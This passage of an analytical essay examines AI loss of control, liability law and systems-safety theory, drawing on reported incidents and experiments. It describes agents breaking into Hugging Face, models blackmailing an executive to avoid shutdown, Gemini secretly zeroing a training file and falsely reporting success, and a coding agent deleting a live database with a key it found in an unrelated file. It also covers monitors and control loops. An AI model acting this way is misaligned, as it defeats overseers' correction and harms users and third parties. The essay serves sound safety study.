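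Ferguson's record reflects a narrower view of liability than his remarks in Austin. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. As Brinsa explains, Ferguson held that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool to break the law. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court decision backs the Austin remarks. If the FTC applied a similar knowledge test to OpenAI, the warnings of May and June would matter more than anything in the agents' chains of thought.

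Hacking law is a worse fit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are not well equipped to cover what agents do, although Ohm agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators. An employee who had knowingly done what the agents did could face prosecution. But no published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so there may be no one to prosecute under that statute.

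The European Union relies less on intent. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

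Hugging Face could not have used these rules even if they had applied in July, because they compensate individuals and because OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test, not supplying them as a product. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can restrict it. This defence gives some support to the warning by Nguyen and colleagues about language, since a company that has convinced people its agents' behaviour was unprecedented is partway to proving the defence.

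In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That description fits Hugging Face's position well. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

Lawmakers can write such a rule without deciding that an agent is just a tool. The common law has long held the keeper of a tiger liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. This does not require blaming the tiger or showing that the keeper intended the harm. The rule is strict because a tiger, unlike a badly stacked shelf, is inherently dangerous and may try to escape. Employers, too, are sometimes liable for wrongs that their staff committed against orders. Ferguson could hold OpenAI fully responsible on either model. His comparison with a hammer supports his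 argument less well, because nobody at OpenAI deliberately used the agent against Hugging Face.

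## The view that control belongs to the whole system

The dispute over the word "rogue" is about whether the cause of a harmful act lies in the AI agent or in the company that ran it. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, thinks that looking for a single culprit doesn't work once people, software and organisations depend on one another. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in *STPA Handbook* from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, but parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

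On this view, the most useful questions after an AI system causes harm are who was responsible for keeping the system within safe limits, what they could see and what they could do. Asking whether a bug or the machine's own judgement caused the harm is less useful, because it only looks for a part that failed.

### Safety as a control problem

Traditional hazard analysis breaks a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the results. That works if the parts fail independently and behave the same way together as they do alone. Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of how the parts interact. Engineers state the limits the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and then ask who or what enforces them.

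The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends control actions to a controlled process and gets feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its current representation of the process. Many accidents begin when the process model is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines on landing. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, their sensors falsely signalled touchdown, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

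Control loops are also layered. An aircraft's automation controls its moving surfaces, the pilots control the automation, and air traffic controllers direct the pilots. Managers, regulators and courts form higher layers, with their own control actions and often poorer feedback.

Leveson and others built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on this model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They then draw the control loops and ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four ways: the controller does not give a command that is needed, gives one that is harmful in the circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. Finally, the analysts look for why each unsafe action might occur, and why the process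 might not carry out a safe one.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. This claim covers only the categories, and an analyst can still overlook a situation in which a command would be dangerous.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how people can lose control to software that meets its specification and contains no AI. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Boeing countered this with a function called MCAS. If a sensor reported too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could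 stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, which adjust the same stabiliser. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but their last few corrections were not enough, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the two sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and the crash killed 157 people.

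The safety engineer Dewi Daniels found no evidence that MCAS had failed to meet its requirements. In *Correctness by Construction* (2020), a message to a system safety mailing list, he argued that the requirements themselves specified unsafe behaviour, apparently because Boeing's engineers had considered only a single activation.

The table applies STPA's four categories to two of the control actions involved.

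| How the action is unsafe | MCAS moves the nose down | Pilots cut off the electric trim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The nose keeps pitching up at a high angle of attack | MCAS keeps pushing the nose down |
| Harmful in the circumstances | A faulty sensor reports a high angle during a normal climb | Pilots lose powered trim that was working properly |
| Wrong time or order | The nose comes down too late to help | Pilots cut off the trim before using it to level the aircraft |
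| Wrong duration | The movement continues, burst after burst, when the nose is already low | Pilots restore the trim while the sensor is still wrong |

The Lion Air crew never cut off the trim. The Ethiopian crew apparently did, but the aircraft was still pitched so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight recorder suggests they later turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds after they used it, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

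The reasons involve every level of control. MCAS's process model was one reading from one sensor. The Lion Air pilots' model of the aircraft did not include MCAS because the flight manual and training had left it out, according to the head of Indonesia's investigation, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The feedback was also confusing on both flights, because the same bad sensor shook the captain's control column, which is normally a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

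Boeing's model of the pilots was also wrong. Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for one. Its engineers tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never had to deal with the other alarms it would have set off. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, identifies another assumption, which nobody had written down. The checklist was for a stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts and paused whenever the pilots corrected it, so it may not have looked like a runaway to the crew.

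Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and the FAA then approved the safety assessment that relied on them. The regulator was therefore checking Boeing's work against the same assumptions, with little independent feedback about what pilots would do.

MCAS never locked the pilots out. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, cut off the electric trim and completed the flight by trimming manually. A design that is safe only if every crew quickly makes the right diagnosis depends on the weakest loop in the system, so the earlier crew's success is not enough to blame the later crews. Indonesia's final report listed 89 findings and did not attribute the crash to any single cause, according to Bellamy (2019).

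It is harder to show that STPA would have prevented the crashes. Rose's MIT thesis, which Leveson supervised, applied the method to the same systems and concluded that it helps engineers find and check assumptions about human behaviour. However, anyone analysing the MAX after 2019 already knows which problems to look for. Better evidence comes from comparisons summarised by STPA's own developers, Leveson and Thomas. They report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many that they missed. In some comparisons, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about.

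### Applying STPA to AI

In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues used STPA to work out how people might lose control of an AI system in use. In their control loop, people are the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. People can reword the AI's instructions, add safeguards, replace the model or shut it down. The analysis leaves out AI systems that act as controllers, as MCAS did in the aircraft. It also leaves out interactions among several agents, such as the cooperation that made the July 2026 attack possible.

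Several of the scenarios can happen without any misbehaviour by the AI. A company may refuse to switch off a system because its business has come to depend on it. Managers may drop a safeguard after a year without incidents, mistaking luck for proof that they never needed it. Or the AI may act faster than anyone can respond.

Other scenarios would be strange in an aircraft. An AI could behave well during tests because it recognises them, leaving people with a false process model. It could tamper with the feedback they receive, or manipulate the login system so that a genuine order appears to come from an impostor. An AI that understands the system's purpose better than the person giving an order might also refuse because it can see that obeying would be dangerous, so disobedience is not always the unsafe outcome.

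These cases differ from ordinary STPA mainly because the controlled process may have its own model of the controller. A stabiliser has no information about what the pilot can see. Engineers are used to feedback that is late, missing or wrong, but with an AI they must also consider feedback that is wrong because the AI gains something by it.

The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 mostly fit the more ordinary scenarios. On 27 June, responders had feedback about the agents and could have stopped the run, but they misinterpreted the agents' messages. During the break-in, much of the feedback was missing because OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on those tests. Neither failure required the agents to deceive a person.

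Barrett and colleagues do not attempt to solve misalignment, and they leave open whether the framework would work for AI much more capable than today's. They demonstrate the framework on an invented intelligence agency whose AI scans chats for bomb threats. They found it easy to apply but did not test it against another method, so the demonstration shows only that the framework can be used.

### Normal accidents

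The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than Leveson, who assumes that better design can keep a complex system under control. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he identified two properties that make a system prone to disaster. Interactive complexity means that its parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one creates new interactions.

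The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the idea to the attack on Hugging Face, but disagrees with Perrow about what to do next. Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The think tank argues that society can also decide that the accidents cost less than rebuilding, and learn from them.

Its precedent is the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student at Cornell released a program to measure the size of the early internet, but an ordinary programming mistake made it spread out of his control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. System administrators who already knew one another improvised a defence. Within weeks, Carnegie Mellon University had announced an emergency response team, although a wider network of such teams took some 15 years to build. The think tank compares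 this accident with the agents' deliberate break-in because both call for responders who already trust each other.

Perrow's two properties describe OpenAI's test environment. One package server served as a software store, a message board and a way out to the internet, and once the agents had a foothold at Hugging Face, they spread within hours. His claim that such accidents are inevitable fits less well, because he was writing about accidents that good management could not have prevented, and OpenAI's staff had several warnings of this one.

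The essay also overstates how long the victim went without knowing what had happened. According to the essay, the truth came out weeks later in a conference talk, but OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Learning from accidents is a sound policy only while the accidents stay small enough to learn from, and people worried about more capable agents dispute that they will.

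### Losing control when no machine gains it

STAMP and Perrow's work both rely on readers already knowing what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think most writing about AI does too. They define control as the ability to "set and get goals", meaning to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery.

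They set out four requirements, which a delivery company can illustrate:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** The company must be able to choose its delivery targets and replace any that prove unrealistic.
- **A working control loop.** It has to sense where its parcels are, decide what to do and act on the decision, over and over.
- **Requisite variety.** It needs enough different ways of responding to cope with whatever traffic, weather and customers bring.
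- **Aligned goals.** What its drivers are trying to achieve must fit what the company is trying to achieve. A bonus for punctual delivery is one way to arrange this.

Requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In its simplest form it is a counting argument. Suppose the surroundings can produce D different disturbances and the system has R different responses. If any one response gives a different result for each disturbance, then:

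number of possible outcomes ≥ D / R

With 100 disturbances and 20 responses, at least five outcomes remain possible, so the system cannot guarantee the single outcome that people want. Chin and colleagues add that what a system could do matters less than what it will do. OpenAI had the means to stop the tests on 27 June, but this did not help because nobody chose to use them.

People can fail to meet any of these requirements without a machine gaining power over them. If AI-generated submissions swamp a scientific journal, for example, its editors may no longer be able to find the good papers. The editors have then lost control of something they care about, even though no AI system has taken charge of the journal and the systems that wrote the submissions may have done exactly what their users asked.

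By this definition, a company that loses its invoices has lost some control whether a faulty date comparison or an AI agent deleted them, because either way it can no longer reliably collect what it is owed. Chin and colleagues accept this consequence and observe that losses of control in their sense are very old. Their definition is good for working out what people need to protect, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know which AI systems are dangerous, since almost any serious setback would count as a loss of control.

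*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the same idea to a whole society. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Each company or ministry might sensibly delegate a little more to AI, and no AI system would have to resist anyone. In the paper's words, quoted by Chin and colleagues, people could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's.

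This is passive loss of control in its most extreme form. An off switch would do little to prevent it, because it would be hard to get anyone to use the switch while their competitors keep going. The argument is a forecast, however, and hard to test. Institutions have often neglected the people they were supposed to serve, so it would be difficult to tell how much of any future neglect was due to AI.

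Gradual disempowerment also does not fit the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division directs attention to the last step before a harm and away from the structural conditions that made that step likely, such as competition between companies. David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also objected to the division in 2023.

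The July 2026 attack is also hard to classify as either misuse or accident. Nobody at OpenAI set out to misuse the agents, but "accident" hardly describes what followed a decision to continue after a warning. The *International AI Safety Report* covers gradual disempowerment in its third category, systemic risks, but separates passive loss of control from active. In July the two occurred together, since people had stopped watching closely and the agents got around the remaining barriers.

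### A component that plans

The breadth of the systems view is also its weakness. Leveson and Thomas write that STAMP omits no causes. If every accident is by definition a case of inadequate control, then we learn nothing specific about AI agents by classifying the attack on Hugging Face that way. Describing rental cars on a ferry and hundreds of cooperating hackers in the same terms may obscure the important difference between them.

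That difference appears once people respond. MCAS could repeat its command after five seconds, but it had no other way to move the stabiliser once the earlier Lion Air crew cut off the electric trim. A planning agent that loses one route can search for another. In Ashby's terms, it may add to D whenever people add to R, so giving people more responses does not necessarily reduce the number of possible outcomes.

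Defenders of STPA can answer that the method never assumed obedience. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that a controlled process will follow instructions, and their control loops have always included people, who ignore instructions and hide their mistakes. Barrett and colleagues compare an AI system to a large organisation, which is collectively far more capable than the chief executive who controls it. In one of their scenarios, an AI obeys an order only when the order does not interfere with its goals. STPA's model can therefore represent a component that plans around its constraints.

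A systems analysis can include such a component without being able to predict what it will do. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ in kind from people in its speed, in how hard it optimises and in how widely it could deceive. An STPA of OpenAI's tests would probably have caught the shared package server and the missing monitors, since engineers could see both on a diagram. It could also have included "an agent finds another way out" as a scenario. But it could not have predicted which unknown flaw the agents would find, or how many more they would look for after the first repair. Predicting this requires evidence about how the particular model behaves when something blocks it, and for that, supporters of the systems view have to draw on the work of people who think an agent's decisions are a separate hazard.

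There may also be AI systems for which no control structure would work. Barrett and colleagues think trying to draw one would still be worthwhile, because the attempt could show the designers that they should not build the system. Perrow came to a similar conclusion about some technologies of the 1980s, none of which could plan.

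## Whether AI failures follow a goal or scatter at random

The case for treating an agent's decisions as a separate hazard depends on its unwanted acts serving some goal. If they are random, much of ordinary reliability engineering still works. For example, if three copies of a disk-cleaning agent each occasionally pick a wrong folder at random, two will seldom pick the same one, so a majority vote will stop most mistakes. But if all three have learned to prefer the largest folder whatever it contains, the vote will not stop them from deleting a company's invoices when those are in the largest folder.

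### Bias and variance

Statisticians call the repeated kind of error bias and the scattered kind variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual results from their own average. The researchers then added up both quantities over a set of tasks and calculated the share of error that came from scatter:

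error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no common direction. For example, suppose two agents should each delete exactly ten files, and each tries four times.

| Agent | Files deleted | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 15, 13, 15 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
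| B | 6, 14, 7, 13 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 |

Agent B's four results average exactly ten, so an engineer who could combine them would get the right answer. Agent A's results average 14, and more runs would not bring that average closer to ten.

Most of the real tasks did not have numerical answers, so the researchers adapted the formula. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how far the model's probabilities for the options were from the correct answer. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed in each run and compared that list with one in which every test passed.

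The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used questions from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, along with programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Other questions covered topics such as a model's attitude to being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently on nearly every run.

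### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every setting Hägele and colleagues tested, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions could explain this, since models tend to spend longer on them, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent.

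*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the correlation between longer reasoning and error-incoherence. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more answer options look justified than a short one can. If so, the correlation would come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. It is still useful to someone deciding how far to trust a long run, but it does not establish that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

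Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

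From these results, the researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This gives some support to the view that "rogue" AI is ordinary engineering failure. It also suggests a familiar remedy, averaging the answers from several runs. When the researchers did this with o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same.

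Averaging is much harder once an agent acts. A company can compare 32 answers to an exam question before choosing one, but it can't average an action like deleting a database once it has happened. Copies of the agent would have to agree on a plan beforehand, which takes time and helps only if they are not all biased in the same direction.

Hägele and colleagues also state an exception. They believe their tasks rewarded what people actually wanted. Where developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, they worry that bias would come to dominate as the model improved, because the model would get better at reaching the wrong target. The boat that circled a lagoon for points was trained towards such an objective. OpenAI's training also rewarded some of the conduct that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so the forecast of industrial accidents may not apply to cases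 like it.

### What the measure leaves out

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the Anthropic paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. A model that made almost no errors could score very high on incoherence if those few errors were scattered, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the paper emphasised the results that supported its conclusion. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions. In the imitation experiment, the small models' bias came from lack of ability, so it is poor evidence about what a capable model with a wrong aim would do.

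In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the paper's side conceded part of this. In one reply, they agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In another, they apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. They argued that a model secretly scheming towards one outcome would show up as bias, so the measure does not rule out such models by assumption. They also maintained that the link between task length and the scatter of errors was extremely robust, whatever one concluded about size.

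That defence works for a model that schemes in most runs, but not for one that seldom does. Take an act that a model should never commit but does commit in a fraction p of its runs. Score each run 1 if the act occurs and 0 if it does not, and use squared error, as the researchers did for programming tasks. Then:

bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error = p

error-incoherence = 1 − p

An agent that plans a break-in with great care, but in only one run out of a thousand, scores 0.999 on this measure, which classes its failures as almost entirely random. The score is useful to an engineer, because two other copies would nearly always outvote one that planned a break-in. But it doesn't measure how purposefully that copy would act once it had started, and the vote is useless if the copy can act alone.

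A break-in that takes days also depends on consistency within a run. One reply to RobertM acknowledged that the paper had not studied whether a model's errors within a single transcript are related. In July 2026, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack, which would put their error-incoherence below 0.1. But they had been influencing one another, so they were not independent runs.

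The experiments measured wrong answers, failed software tests and changeable opinions in models from 2025, and included no unauthorised access, deletion or concealment. Applying the results to an agent that breaks rules means assuming that its harmful acts vary in the same way as its mistakes in a science exam.

### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment" tested harmful acts more directly. In 2025, the company placed 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces where they could act against their employer. In the best-known scenario, the model handled email for a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Bölling reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96% of the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash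 did so equally often, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of tests, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These acts followed a consistent pattern. If blackmail is scored as a forbidden act, committing it in 96% of runs gives an error-incoherence of 0.04, so very little of the error was random. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, almost none of the models blackmailed the executive, so they were responding to the situation rather than sending threats at random.

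In another version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that it did not treat the scenario as a harmless puzzle. But the researchers did not control which belief the model settled on, and whatever led it to state that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely.

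Critics think such scenarios encourage the behaviour they test for. Anthropic had put a secret and a threat in the same inbox, and had deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They thought both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked adequate controls and were too quick to describe behaviour in human terms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) discussed a later experiment, in which Claude defied a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive to keep reporting a safety problem. It questioned what a constructed scenario can prove, as well as the incentives of the company that builds it.

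The criticism is a strong argument against using the 96% as a forecast, because office workers rarely leave evidence of an affair where their software will read it an hour before they switch that software off. It is a weaker argument against the claim that models can act consistently towards an unwanted end, because most models did not use the same secret in the control condition.

Anthropic has since said it believes the blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story without any lasting wish to survive, though the executive would have received the same threat either way. Anthropic reports that it has removed the behaviour from its newer models, so a consistent failure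 can sometimes be easier to repair than a scattered one, because developers know what to train against.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project inside Google DeepMind. When Gemini objected to the project team's plan to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, the project lead replied that the decision was final and restricted where Gemini could post.

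Gemini considered cancelling the training run, but reasoned that people would notice and restart it. It then found that the program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking whether anyone had approved it. Gemini put a file of zeros there, so the planned change had no effect, and reported that the run had finished without errors. It admitted the substitution only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

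The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. Because Gemini had only 20 runs, its true rate of secret sabotage could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

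Gemini's error-incoherence is 0.05 if any unauthorised interference counts as an error, but 0.45 if only secret interference does. Gemini also varied its methods. In some runs it rewrote the training program and invented the expected measurements. Nearly all the runs ended in the same way, but an analyst who compared only the commands would see a good deal of scatter.

In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted differently from run to run. Lynch and colleagues had it help the founder of a failing start-up who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. In one run the model altered the record of the payment. In another it refused to send investors the misleading figure, and in a third it sent the figure but later warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. The model had reasons for each act, but the acts shared no common goal. An agent can therefore be unpredictable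 without making random slips, because it may pursue a different sensible-looking purpose in each run.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, often adjusting the details to particular models, and they warn against ranking models by their failure rates. They also checked whether Gemini suspected a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced that suspicion and in four of the eight in which it didn't. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, blackmailing less often when it voiced suspicion, but 20 Gemini runs are too few for the difference to mean much.

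### The quality of the laboratory evidence

Risto Uuk and colleagues graded such experiments in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the October 2026 review that rated the evidence for reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and self-preservation as "weakly plausible". Three of the researchers rated each study separately on three kinds of validity, then settled differences by majority vote:

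- **Construct validity** is whether an experiment measures the property it claims to measure. A model that recites facts about itself from memory, for instance, may not understand its situation.
- **Content validity** is whether the experiment covers the whole property or only one part of it.
- **External validity** is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

They then combined the ratings with the direction of the results. They also judged agency, persuasion and strategic deception "weakly plausible". For autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, the two available studies had opposite results, so they judged it "speculative". They judged situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

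Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments, but the reviewers could not tell whether the models were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or reproducing a pattern that the artificial instructions had suggested. Summerfield and colleagues raised much the same doubt, and repeating the experiment would not remove it.

The reviewers scored strictly. They called a study's evidence speculative if it was insufficient on any one kind of validity, however striking the result. But they had chosen studies partly for their influence, which favoured dramatic findings, since studies that find nothing attract less attention. They point out that even this selection produced no verdict stronger than "weakly plausible".

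The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and some of its conclusions no longer hold up well. Its conclusion about situational awareness was always sensitive to the scoring, and looks doubtful now that Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentions a possible test in more than half its runs. Uuk and colleagues also see a limit to how good laboratory evidence can become. No responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the public internet to test whether it can. More realistic evidence has to come from unplanned incidents.

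### Incidents in real work

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied information about their best internal models for that report. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the objection to Anthropic's blackmail scenario does not apply to these cases.

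Of the 44 incidents, 18 happened while METR was testing what the models could do. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and METR believes most of these occurred in real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 of the 44, an agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

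The catalogue shows that deliberate overreach happens without a contrived scenario. It can't be used to estimate what share of AI failures are deliberate, because METR included only incidents that looked deliberate. METR also chose only the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 successful cheats. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more.

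METR had very little information in many cases, and it now wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents. The investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The PocketOS deletion

One of the better documented incidents happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a furious account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

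The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a set of credentials did not match, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for the access key it needed and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. The volume held the live data. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation, and the backups that Crane knew of were on the same volume. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings.

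In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data from other copies. The reply disputes Crane's claim that every key had full powers. Narrower keys existed, but Railway admits its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Deletions through the website could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the route the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

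Nobody can measure the bias or variance of the PocketOS deletion, because that Friday's events can't be repeated 30 times. Four questions can still give some evidence of whether the failure followed a goal or was random: whether anyone had forbidden the act, whether the agent registered the prohibition, whether the act served its task, and whether a more capable agent would have been more or less likely to do it.

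The agent's rules prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's wording therefore did not cover the deletion, though its purpose plainly did. Nobody had told the agent that it could use a key from an unrelated file. An engineer would recognise these rules as an incomplete specification, but a human contractor would have been expected to understand what they meant.

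**Did the agent register the prohibition?** When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted the rule and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) took this to mean that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. The confession can't support that conclusion, because the agent wrote it afterward in answer to an accusing question, and a language model will readily produce a fitting explanation whether or not it describes what led to the act. Even in the confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its reasoning just before the command would be better evidence, though Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning with caution too.

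Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The agent was therefore pursuing a goal, but that goal did not require losing the live data, which served no purpose.

A more capable agent would probably have checked which data the volume held, and kept it. But it would also be better at finding keys in unrelated files, and this agent responded to a credential problem by looking for a key. More capability would make the wrong guess rarer, but not necessarily the search for access.

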